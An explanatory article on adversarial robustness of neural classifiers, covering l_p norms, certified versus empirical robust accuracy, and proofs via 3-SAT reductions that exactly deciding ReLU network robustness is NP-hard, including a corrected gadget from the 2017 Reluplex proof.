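# Why robustness to norm-bounded perturbations is hard to compute, and what empirical defence claims can show

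## Background: what is measured, and what "computationally hard" means

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning classifier keeps its output when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. A neural network that labels a photograph correctly may label it differently after pixel changes that a person would not notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, which are training methods or added components meant to rule out such changes or make them harder to find. The usual evidence for a defence is the percentage of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The conclusions this percentage supports depend on its exact definition and on how hard the underlying quantity is to compute.

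### Classifiers, perturbations and distance

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input x is a list of n numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods for proving robustness, describes the standard neural classifier, which computes a confidence score for every class and returns the class with the highest score.

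A perturbation is a list of n numbers added to x. Nearly all the work uses one of three norms to measure its size. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the changes, the l_2 norm is their ordinary Euclidean length, and the l_infinity norm is the largest absolute change. These norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 0.03 gives a perturbation of size 0.03 in l_infinity, about 1.66 in l_2 and about 92 in l_1. Shifting only one number by 0.9 gives a perturbation of size 0.9 in all three. The first perturbation is thirty times smaller than the second under l_infinity but about a hundred times larger under l_1.

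The l_p ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance epsilon of x, measured in the l_p norm. Here it includes inputs at distance exactly epsilon, which some papers exclude. In two dimensions the ball is a diamond for l_1, a disc for l_2 and a square for l_infinity. At the same epsilon the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, and this nesting holds in any number of dimensions. Showing robustness in the l_infinity norm is therefore enough to show it in the others at the same epsilon, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) points out.

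*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) defines a classifier f as robust at x with radius r if f(x') = f(x) for every x' in the ball of radius r around x. An adversarial example is an input in the ball that f labels differently from x. The minimum distortion of x is the distance from x to the nearest input that f labels differently, so f is robust at x with radius r exactly when the minimum distortion is greater than r.

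Robustness in this sense is easy to achieve without accuracy, since a classifier that labels every input "cat" never changes its label. Evaluations therefore combine robustness with correctness. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have no adversarial example within epsilon. It depends on the classifier, test set, norm and epsilon.

### Three accuracies and their order

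To find the true robust accuracy, an evaluator must determine, for each test image, whether the ball of inputs around it contains an adversarial example. Li and colleagues write this question as a minimisation. The margin at a point is the score for the correct label y minus the score for some other label y'. If the smallest margin in the ball is positive for every choice of y', the ball contains no adversarial example. Existing methods differ in what they establish about this smallest margin.

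An attack is a heuristic search for an adversarial example. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small step changes the score fastest. Every point that an attack visits lies in the ball, so the margin there is an upper bound on the smallest margin in the ball. If the margin at a visited point is negative, that point is an adversarial example, which anyone can verify by running the classifier on it. If the attack finds no such point, one may still exist elsewhere in the ball. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after a stated set of attacks.

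An exact (or complete) verifier, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. A relaxation replaces the minimisation with an easier problem that over-estimates what the network can output, which gives a lower bound on the smallest margin. A positive bound proves that no adversarial example exists within epsilon, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which either kind of method has proved that no adversarial example lies within epsilon.

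On the same inputs, with the same classifier, norm and epsilon, the three figures come in a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Each inequality holds because one set of inputs is contained in another. An input with a valid proof has no adversarial example, so it counts towards true robust accuracy. An input with no adversarial example survives every attack that stays inside the ball, so it counts towards empirical robust accuracy. The reverse implications do not hold, because a verifier that uses a relaxation can fail to prove that a robust input is robust, and an attack can miss an adversarial example. Li and colleagues describe attack and verification as over-estimating and under-estimating the same quantity, respectively. They add that an attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would be a complete verifier.

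The ordering is guaranteed only if the certified and empirical figures use the same epsilon and the same norm. Some certificates are also probabilistic. Li and colleagues include verifiers that may, with a small preset probability such as 0.1%, certify an input that has an adversarial example. For those verifiers, the left-hand inequality holds only with high probability.

The gap between empirical and true robust accuracy depends on how well the attack suits the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test. Such attacks matter because of gradient masking, a property of some defences that makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. If a defence makes the score flat or erratic around each input, a gradient-following attack stalls, which raises empirical robust accuracy without changing true robust accuracy.

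### The easy case: a linear classifier

For linear classifiers with two labels, a formula gives the minimum distortion exactly, so none of this machinery is necessary. Such a classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching input number, and b is a constant. It returns one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary between the labels is the flat surface where the score is zero.

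Adding a perturbation d to x changes the score by w·d. To reach the boundary, the perturbation has to cancel the whole score, so w·d must equal −(w·x + b). A standard result, Hölder's inequality, limits how much change a perturbation of a given size can buy: the absolute value of w·d is at most ‖w‖_q times ‖d‖_p, where q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm ‖w‖_q is the dual norm. The dual of l_1 is l_infinity, the dual of l_infinity is l_1, and l_2 is its own dual. Dividing through gives

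minimum distortion = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives this distance for each norm, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) also gives the perturbation that attains it. A score of exactly zero counts as a change of label.

For w = (2, −3, 6), b = −0.7 and the input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 2.4 − 0.7 = 2.1.

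| Perturbation measured in | Dual norm of w | Minimum distortion | Cheapest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | l_infinity: 6 | 2.1 / 6 = 0.35 | (0, 0, −0.35) |
| l_2 | l_2: √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7 | 2.1 / 7 = 0.30 | (−0.086, 0.129, −0.257) |
| l_infinity | l_1: 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 | 2.1 / 11 ≈ 0.19 | (−0.19, 0.19, −0.19) |

Under l_1 the total change is what costs, so the cheapest plan spends all of it on the coordinate with the largest weight. Under l_infinity only the largest change costs, so every coordinate moves by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the score. Under l_2 the perturbation is proportional to w itself. With epsilon at 0.25, this classifier is robust at x in l_1 and l_2 and not in l_infinity. (All three perturbed inputs stay between 0 and 1. Where the cheapest perturbation would leave that range, the true minimum distortion over valid images can be larger than the formula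 gives.)

The same arithmetic shows why tiny changes to every pixel are so effective in high dimensions. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, each equal to 1 or −1, its l_1 norm is 3,072, so changing every pixel value by less than 0.01 can reduce a score of 30 to zero.

For a linear classifier, changing the norm only rescales the radius. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* proves that robustness at epsilon in one norm matches robustness at c times epsilon in another, where c is the ratio of the two dual norms of w. In the example, a given l_infinity radius corresponds to an l_2 radius 11/7 times as large for every input. This does not hold for curved or jagged boundaries. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* constructs points that all lie at l_2 distance 1 from the boundary but at various l_1 and l_infinity distances, so no single factor converts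 distances in one norm into distances in another. It concludes that linear classifiers are not a sufficient tool for understanding robustness in general.

### Why the formula fails for ReLU networks

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result, z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an exact verifier for such networks, calls these two cases active and inactive.

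A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it is linear on each of many regions, with creases where they meet. If we fix which units are active, each active unit outputs its weighted sum, each inactive unit outputs zero, and the whole network computes a single linear function of the input. The inputs that produce that pattern of active and inactive units form a region with flat sides, because each unit's condition is a linear inequality. When the input crosses a side, one unit switches and the network computes a different linear function.

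The distance formula works inside one region and knows nothing of the next. Two very small networks with a single input number x show how wrong it can go. Both return the label "positive" while their score is above zero:

- Network A has the score 2 − max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1).
- Network B has the score 2 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

At x = 0.5 both networks have a score of 1.5 and a slope of −1, so the formula gives a distance of 1.5 to the boundary for both. In network A, the second unit becomes active at x = 1 and makes the score fall four times as steeply. The score reaches zero at x = 1.25, so the true minimum distortion is 0.75, half of what the formula gives. In network B, the second unit cancels the fall, the score stays at 1 for every x above 1, and no adversarial example exists at any distance. The two networks have the same scores for all x up to 1, so examining them only near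 x = 0.5 cannot distinguish them.

The obvious fix is to search the regions one at a time. Within each region, finding the nearest point with a score of zero or below is a routine optimisation problem. For l_1 and l_infinity, it is a linear programme (minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints). The smallest distance found across all regions is the minimum distortion. But there can be too many regions to search, because a network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n patterns. Some patterns never occur (in network A, the second unit cannot be active while the first is inactive), but in general the count grows very quickly. Katz and colleagues note that splitting on every unit can produce 2^n sub-problems, and that this growth also occurs in practice. They tested their method on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLU units each, which allows up to 2^300 patterns,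 or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

One slow method does not show that the problem is hard, because a cleverer method might skip nearly all the regions. Researchers use complexity theory to rule out fast methods in general.

### Decision problems, P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory deals mostly with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions posed for a whole class of cases. One example is "given a ReLU network, an input x, a norm and a number epsilon, is there an adversarial example within epsilon of x?" Each specific choice of network, x, norm and epsilon is an instance. Complexity theorists ask how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the length of the instance when it is written out as data.

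An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on instances of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, which a computer finishes almost instantly, while an exponential-time algorithm that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which no computer will finish. The class P contains the decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Deciding robustness for linear classifiers is in P because the distance formula needs only one pass over the weights.

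The class NP contains the decision problems whose yes-answers come with evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Finding that evidence may be much harder. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can quickly check the friendships among 300 given users, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of that size.

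The question "is there an adversarial example within epsilon of x?" fits the same pattern. If the answer is yes, the adversarial example is the evidence, and we can check it by measuring its distance from x, running the network once, and comparing labels.

For the opposite question, "is the classifier robust at x?", an adversarial example is evidence for the answer no. Problems whose no-answers have quickly checkable evidence make up the class coNP. Nobody knows a form of short evidence for robustness that exists for every robust input of every network. If there were one, NP and coNP would be the same class, which few complexity theorists expect. This difference between the two classes parallels the asymmetry of attacks, which can refute a robustness claim but cannot confirm it.

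### Reductions, 3-SAT and NP-hardness

Complexity theorists compare problems by means of reductions. A reduction is a fast translation of the instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the answer. The standard starting point is 3-SAT. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) calls it "the prototypical NP-complete problem". An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or"; all the clauses must hold together. An example is

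(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Here, setting a and c to true and b to false works, whatever d is. Trying every choice means checking 16 for these four variables and 2^n for n variables. Some algorithms are faster than this, including one from October 2026 that overturned a long-standing assumption about the limits of such speed-ups, but none runs in polynomial time.

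For example, a reduction can turn the problem of colouring a map with three colours, so that no two neighbouring countries match, into 3-SAT. Each country gets three variables, such as "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue", and a clause requiring that at least one is true. Each shared border gets one clause per colour, such as "France is not red or Spain is not red", with one part repeated to bring it up to three. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when the map has a valid colouring, and writing it down takes time roughly in proportion to the number of countries and borders. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for map colouring, so 3-SAT is at least as hard as map colouring.

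To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one. People tend to get this direction backwards. Writing logical formulas as robustness questions shows that answering those questions is at least as hard as solving the formulas, whereas the reverse translation would show only that a good formula solver can help with robustness.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Since every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, reducing 3-SAT to a problem proves that problem NP-hard. Katz and colleagues used such a reduction to show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

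### What NP-hardness assumes and what it covers

If P and NP were the same class, every NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and hardness results of this kind would no longer show that a problem is hard to compute. Nobody has proved that the classes differ, and Fortnow still described the question as open in December 2026. However, Gasarch reported in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019) that 109 of 124 poll respondents (88%) thought P ≠ NP, up from 83% in 2012 and 61% in 2002. The rise partly reflects the questionnaire. In 2002, 22% said they did not know, and Gasarch suspects that the survey software behind the latest poll made people feel they had to pick a side. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%, after AI-generated proofs of two related results had moved the estimate first down and then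 up by a point or two.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that gives the right answer on every instance, but it allows one that is fast on most of the instances people meet and performs very badly on a few. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers that work well on the logical formulas people care about. Katz and colleagues state that their problem is NP-complete, but report that they could ignore many of the ReLU units during the search, which cut the space of possibilities by an order of magnitude or more.

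Worst-case hardness describes how computation grows with instance size across an unlimited family of instances, so it is not a property of any single network. One network with one input is a finite problem and may be easy to solve. For example, if epsilon is so small that no ReLU unit switches on or off anywhere in the ball, the network is linear throughout the ball, and we can use the distance formula to check directly whether the ball contains an adversarial example.

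## Why exact evaluation is NP-hard: a logic formula written as a network

The proof that exact evaluation is NP-hard translates 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues published such a proof in 2017, in an appendix to the paper on their verifier. It covers a broader problem than robustness. Given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, the task is to decide whether some input meets the input constraints and produces an output that meets the output constraints. Searching for an adversarial example in the l_infinity norm is a case of this problem. The input constraints keep each input value within epsilon of its original, and the output constraint puts the score of a wrong label above the score of the correct one.

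A hard problem can have easy special cases, so proving that the question is hard for general constraints does not prove that it is hard for robustness. For example, the robustness of a linear classifier is a special case that can be computed with a single formula. The argument therefore needs a hardness proof for general constraints, and then a network for which answering the hard question is the same as deciding whether an adversarial example exists.

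### Clauses as pieces of a network

Katz and colleagues give the network one input for each variable of the formula, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. They build the rest of the network from small pieces they call gadgets. For now, we assume that every input is exactly 0 or 1.

The negation gadget computes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1. The disjunction gadget handles one clause. It takes the clause's three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation) and computes

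1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

If all three literals are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU unit outputs 0, and the result is 1. The conjunction gadget adds the results for all m clauses, and the output constraint requires the total to equal m.

The formula from the background section is (a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d). With a and c true and b and d false, the literals of the three clauses add up to 1, 1 and 2. Each disjunction gadget outputs 1, so the total is 3 and the constraint holds. If c is also false, the sums are 2, 0 and 3, the gadgets output 1, 0 and 1, and the total of 2 violates the constraint. The ReLU unit stops a clause from counting more than once. Without it, the second assignment would score 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, because the extra true literals in the first and third clauses would more than offset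 the false second clause.

The network needs one ReLU unit per clause, so a computer can construct it in time roughly proportional to the length of the formula. On inputs of 0 and 1, the network meets the output constraint exactly when the corresponding assignment satisfies the formula.

### The gadget that let fractions through

Network inputs are real numbers, however, and linear constraints cannot restrict an input to the two values 0 and 1, because any set of linear inequalities that allows both also allows everything between them. If every input is 1/2, every literal equals 1/2, negated or not. Each clause then sums to 3/2, each disjunction gadget outputs 1, and the total is m. The translation therefore fails, because this input meets the constraint for every formula, including those that no assignment satisfies.

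Katz and colleagues saw the need to exclude such inputs. They chose a very small number ε (unrelated to the radius of the ball) and attached to each input a further gadget that computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and they required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They stated that an x in [0, 1] meets this requirement exactly when it lies within ε of 0 or within ε of 1. If that were true, the rest of their proof would work. A clause with no true literal would contribute at most 3ε, so a total of at least m(1 − ε) would be out of reach whenever ε is below 1/(m + 3). Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 would then recover a satisfying assignment.

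The statement is false. These are the gadget's outputs for ε = 0.1:

| x | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Every output lies between 0 and 0.1. At x = 1/2 both ReLU units are inactive, so the output is 0, which is within the permitted range. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, identified the error and noted that for any ε up to 1/2 the gadget admits every x in [0, 1]. The input with every variable set to 1/2 therefore passes all the tests. Katz and colleagues' original translation thus turns every formula into a yes-instance and does not prove hardness.

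Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

z = max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2

and required z = 0. The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and 1/2, and that distance equals 1/2 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The repair is small. It is the original gadget with ε set to 1/2, together with a demand that the output take its largest value on [0, 1], where the original accepted anything up to that value. With one such gadget per input, the network has an input that meets all the constraints exactly when the formula is satisfiable. According to Sälzer and Lange, a later extended version of the paper by Katz and colleagues also repairs the gadget, in a slightly different way.

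### How long the evidence may be

NP-completeness also requires that the problem belong to NP. Katz and colleagues offered the input itself as evidence for a yes-answer, since one can run the network on it and test the constraints. Their argument omits the requirement that the length of the evidence be bounded by a polynomial in the length of the instance. A real number can have any number of digits, so the input may not meet this requirement.

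If a network chains together k units that each double their input, and the final output must equal 1, then the first input must be 1/2^k, which takes only k binary digits to write. But the original argument did not rule out networks whose only valid inputs need exponentially many digits, or infinitely many.

Sälzer and Lange closed this gap by using the on/off pattern of the ReLU units as the evidence instead, with one bit per unit. Once the pattern is fixed, finding an input that fits it and meets the constraints is a linear programme, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. The checker can therefore compute an input instead of having to read one.

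The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also recovered the original argument. If a linear programme with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose number of digits is polynomially bounded, so every yes-instance has a short input as evidence. Sälzer and Lange wrote that they had never had reason to doubt the NP-completeness claim, and their repairs confirm it. Both halves of the 2017 proof were still incomplete as published, which matters for anyone who cites it.

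### Four ReLU units per clause

The repaired construction still has one output for each variable and one for the clauses, and each must meet an exact constraint, whereas a classifier only compares scores. Sälzer and Lange moved closer to a comparison by combining the constraints into a single output that reaches a known maximum only at satisfying assignments. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) gives a version in which the maximum also gives the number of clauses that have to fail. Soltanalian built this network for a theorem about random noise in network weights, but it is worth studying on its own because we can evaluate it by hand.

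The inputs x1, …, xn range over [0, 1]. The literal "x1" has the value x1 and the literal "not x1" has the value 1 − x1. Each clause gets four ReLU units:

- Three literal units, one for each literal, compute max(0, v − 1/2), where v is the literal's value. Each has output weight 2/3.
- One overflow unit computes max(0, S/3 − 1/3), where S is the sum of the three literal values. Its output weight is −1.

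The network's output g(x) is the weighted sum over all clauses. Suppose every input is 0 or 1 and k of a clause's literals are true. Each true literal contributes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so together they contribute k/3. If k is at least 1, the clause is true and the overflow unit subtracts (k − 1)/3, so the clause adds exactly 1/3 to g(x). If k is 0, the clause is false and all four units output 0, so it adds nothing.

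For the formula (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3), the network has eight ReLU units. The table gives their contributions at two corners of the box and at its centre.

| | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal values, clause 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Literal units, clause 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Overflow unit, clause 1 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| Literal values, clause 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
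| Literal units, clause 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Overflow unit, clause 2 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Output g | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The assignment (1, 0, 0) satisfies both clauses and scores 2/3. The assignment (1, 1, 0) makes the second clause false and scores 1/3. The output is negative at the centre, where the 2017 construction failed.

Other fractional inputs do no better. At (0.7, 0.6, 0.4), the literals of the second clause have values 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. These sum to 1.1, so the disjunction gadget of Katz and colleagues would count the clause as fully true even though no literal in it reaches 1/2. In Soltanalian's network, the clause's three literal units output 0 and its overflow unit subtracts about 0.033. The first clause also contributes about −0.033, so the total is about −0.067, well below the 1/3 that the network outputs at the nearest corner, (1, 1, 0).

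### Why the maximum is always at a corner

Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. It follows that

maximum of g over [0, 1]^n = (m − u)/3

where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. The argument is short if one takes a single clause at a time.

Let δ be the distance from an input to the nearer of 0 and 1. A literal unit, with its weight of 2/3, contributes exactly (v − δ)/3. If v is at least 1/2, then δ = 1 − v, and both expressions equal (2v − 1)/3. If v is below 1/2, then δ = v and both are zero. Let D be the sum of the three distances in the clause. The three literal units together contribute (S − D)/3, and the overflow unit subtracts (S − 1)/3 whenever S is above 1. The clause as a whole contributes

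(min(S, 1) − D)/3

This contribution is at most 1/3, since min(S, 1) is at most 1 and D is at least 0. If the clause is false after we round every input, with 1/2 going to 1, then each of its literals had a value of at most 1/2 before rounding. Each value therefore equals its distance δ, so S equals D. The contribution is then (min(D, 1) − D)/3, which is at most zero.

So at any point in the box, a clause contributes at most 1/3 if it is true after rounding and at most 0 if it is false. At the rounded corner, it contributes exactly that maximum. The output at the corner is therefore at least as large as the output at the original point, and it is largest at the corner whose assignment leaves the fewest clauses false.

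The repaired gadget works because the distances δ penalize fractional inputs, separately in every clause where the variable appears. Moving an input away from 0 or 1 can partly satisfy several false clauses at once, but the penalty in each of those clauses is at least as large as the gain.

Soltanalian also checked the identity by computer on 18 random formulas with 4 to 7 variables and 18 to 47 clauses. The networks had 72 to 188 ReLU units. An exact optimiser found each network's maximum without using the formula, and the maxima agreed with (m − u)/3 to within rounding error.

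### The box as an l_infinity ball

This becomes a question about adversarial examples if the original input is the centre (1/2, …, 1/2), because the box [0, 1]^n is the l_infinity ball of radius 1/2 around that point. At the centre, every literal unit outputs 0 and every overflow unit outputs 1/6, so the network outputs −m/6.

Now build a classifier with two labels. The score for "satisfied" is g(x), and the score for "not satisfied" is a constant t strictly between (m − 1)/3 and m/3, for example m/3 − 1/6. The centre gets the label "not satisfied", since −m/6 is below t. The rest of the ball depends on the formula:

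- If some assignment satisfies every clause, then u = 0 and the output at that corner is m/3. This is above t, so the corner is an adversarial example.
- If no assignment satisfies every clause, then u is at least 1 and the output never exceeds (m − 1)/3. This is below t everywhere in the ball, so the classifier is robust at the centre with radius 1/2.

An adversarial example within 1/2 of the centre therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In the two-clause example with t = 1/2, the corner (1, 0, 0) is an adversarial example and the corner (1, 1, 0) is not. Every adversarial example, including those away from the corners, gives a satisfying assignment when rounded to a corner. Rounding cannot lower the output, so the output at that corner is still above (m − 1)/3, which is possible only if the assignment satisfies all m clauses.

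The eight possible clauses on three variables, one for each way of placing the negations, give a robust case. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the maximum is 7/3, which is below t = 5/2, and the classifier is robust at the centre. Soltanalian pairs this formula with one that replaces (x1 or x2 or x3), the clause that is false when all three variables are false, with a repeat of one of the others. The new formula has a single satisfying assignment, (0, 0, 0), and the maximum rises to 8/3. The two networks have 32 ReLU units each and differ only in the four that belong to the replaced clause. The first network has no adversarial example within the radius, while all of the second network's adversarial examples lie in the one eighth of the ball that rounds to (0, 0, 0).

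The network has 4m ReLU units, and its weights and constants are simple fractions, so writing it down takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm that decided robustness for every ReLU network, input and radius would therefore decide 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. The same holds for a polynomial-time algorithm that computed true robust accuracy exactly. On a test set containing only the centre, with the correct label "not satisfied", true robust accuracy is 100% if the formula is unsatisfiable and 0% if it is satisfiable. Computing the minimum distortion is at least as hard as deciding 3-SAT, because comparing the distortion with 1/2 determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

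### Other norms and the general theorem

The four-unit network cannot be used unchanged for the l_2 norm. The corners of the box lie at an l_2 distance of √n/2 from the centre, and a ball large enough to contain them also contains points outside the box. The bound fails outside the box, where a clause with literal values 2, 0 and 0 contributes 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, twice what a true clause should contribute.

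In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within L^p distance epsilon of a given input is NP-complete for every p above 0, including infinity. Proving that there is none is coNP-complete, meaning that the problem is in coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it. These results also hold for attacks that aim at one particular wrong label, and for all classifiers that run in polynomial time.

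Their proof assumes that inputs have fixed precision, as image files and 32-bit numbers do. Two different inputs then always differ by at least some small amount μ. This allows ReLU units to compute a perfect yes-or-no test, namely

(max(0, s) − max(0, s − μ)) / μ

which is 0 when s is zero or negative and 1 when s is at least μ. Between 0 and μ the output rises along a ramp, but no input ever lands on the ramp. With s = x − 1/2, the test determines exactly whether an input lies above 1/2. The network reads every input above 1/2 as true and every other input as false, and then evaluates the formula with exact 0s and 1s. Fixed precision thus removes the problem of fractional truth values that caught out Katz and colleagues. It also removes the problem of long evidence, since an adversarial example takes no more digits than any other input.

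The centre encodes the assignment in which every variable is false. If that assignment satisfied the formula, the centre would have the wrong label, so Marro and Lombardi add a rule that always gives the centre the label 0. Every other input gets the label 1 exactly when the assignment it encodes satisfies the formula.

All that matters is which side of 1/2 each coordinate is on, so an input need not be at a corner to encode an assignment. With 100 variables and a radius of 1/2, inputs with every coordinate at 0.5 ± 0.05 fit inside the l_2 ball, and inputs with every coordinate at 0.5 ± 0.005 fit inside the l_1 ball, provided the grid is fine enough to contain them. Each ball therefore contains encodings of all 2^100 assignments, so the choice of norm makes no difference to the hardness.

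A similar hardness result holds without the fixed-precision assumption. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) treats inputs as real numbers and shows that deciding classification robustness in the l_infinity norm is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Wurm extends the hardness to every l_p norm with p ≥ 1 by adding layers in front of the network. These layers leave a smaller ball unchanged and map the rest of the larger ball into it, so that points such as those outside the box cannot invalidate the proof.

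Wurm's proof that the problem is in coNP, like the repair by Sälzer and Lange, works by guessing an on/off pattern and solving a linear programme. It covers l_1 and l_infinity but fails for l_2, because linear inequalities cannot describe the curved surface of an l_2 ball. This is a limit of the proof technique and does not make l_2 robustness harder. Finding the l_2-nearest point of a flat-sided region is a convex quadratic problem, which can also be solved in polynomial time.

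Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) state in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding worst-case perturbations of ReLU networks is NP-hard, and give this as a reason to expect gradient-based searches to have difficulty. Their training method uses smooth units instead of ReLUs and penalises perturbations by their distance instead of limiting them to the usual fixed radius. If the penalty is large enough, the search has a single peak and gradient steps find it quickly. The drawback is that the method handles only small to moderate amounts of robustness.

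### Evidence for and against robustness

The pair of results from Marro and Lombardi gives the two possible answers very different standing. "Not robust" is a claim that some input in the ball has a different label. "Robust" is a claim about every input in the ball. (Training a network to be robust combines the two kinds of claim, and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is harder still.)

A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network with 100 inputs and 1,600 ReLU units. If the formula is satisfiable, anyone who knows a satisfying assignment can publish its 100 values as proof that the classifier is not robust. A reader checks that each value lies between 0 and 1, evaluates the 1,600 units, and compares the output with t. The proof is valid whether the values came from years of computation, a lucky guess or a gradient-based attack. Similarly, a single image can prove that an image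 classifier is not robust.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the classifier is robust, but a single input can't prove this the way an adversarial example proves that a classifier is not robust. Soltanalian's theorem reduces the question from infinitely many points to the 2^100 (about 10^30) corners of the box. A list of the outputs at every corner would be a valid proof, but it would be too long to write down or read. A shorter proof may exist for a particular formula. The question is whether every robust case has a proof that is short and quick to check.

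If every robust combination of network, input and radius had a short proof of robustness, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof too, because we could write the formula as a network and use the proof that the network is robust. Since every problem in coNP reduces to recognising unsatisfiable formulas, NP and coNP would then be equal. Unless they are, some robust classifiers have no short proof of robustness in any format, whatever verifier produces it. This obstacle is separate from the time it takes to find a proof. An author with unlimited computing power would still face it when trying to convince a reader with an ordinary computer.

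Many robust cases have short proofs, sometimes on the same network. Each clause contributes at most 1/3 at every point of the box, so the output of Soltanalian's network never exceeds m/3 for any formula with m clauses. If we raise the constant t from just below m/3 to just above it, this bound proves the classifier robust at the centre for every such formula. With t just below m/3, a proof of robustness must show that no assignment satisfies the formula.

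## How far the hardness reaches: approximate answers, small networks and easy cases

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm decides robustness exactly for every ReLU network. Few users need an algorithm that is both exact and fully general. An estimate of the minimum distortion that is always within a factor of two would serve most purposes, and many networks are small, shallow or specially structured. Some of these approximate or restricted problems are as hard as the original, but others have fast exact algorithms, and the difficulty sometimes depends on the norm.

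### Estimating the minimum distortion

Suppose a verifier guarantees that no adversarial example lies within radius r of an input. The true minimum distortion r_0 is then at least r, and the ratio r_0/r measures how loose the guarantee is. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep this ratio within (1 − o(1)) ln n in the l_1 norm for every network with n ReLU units. Since the o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, this rules out guaranteeing a ratio of 0.99 ln n for large networks, which is about 9.1 when n is 10,000. This limit applies to the worst case, and on small trained networks their certified bounds came within a factor of two to three of the exact distortion.

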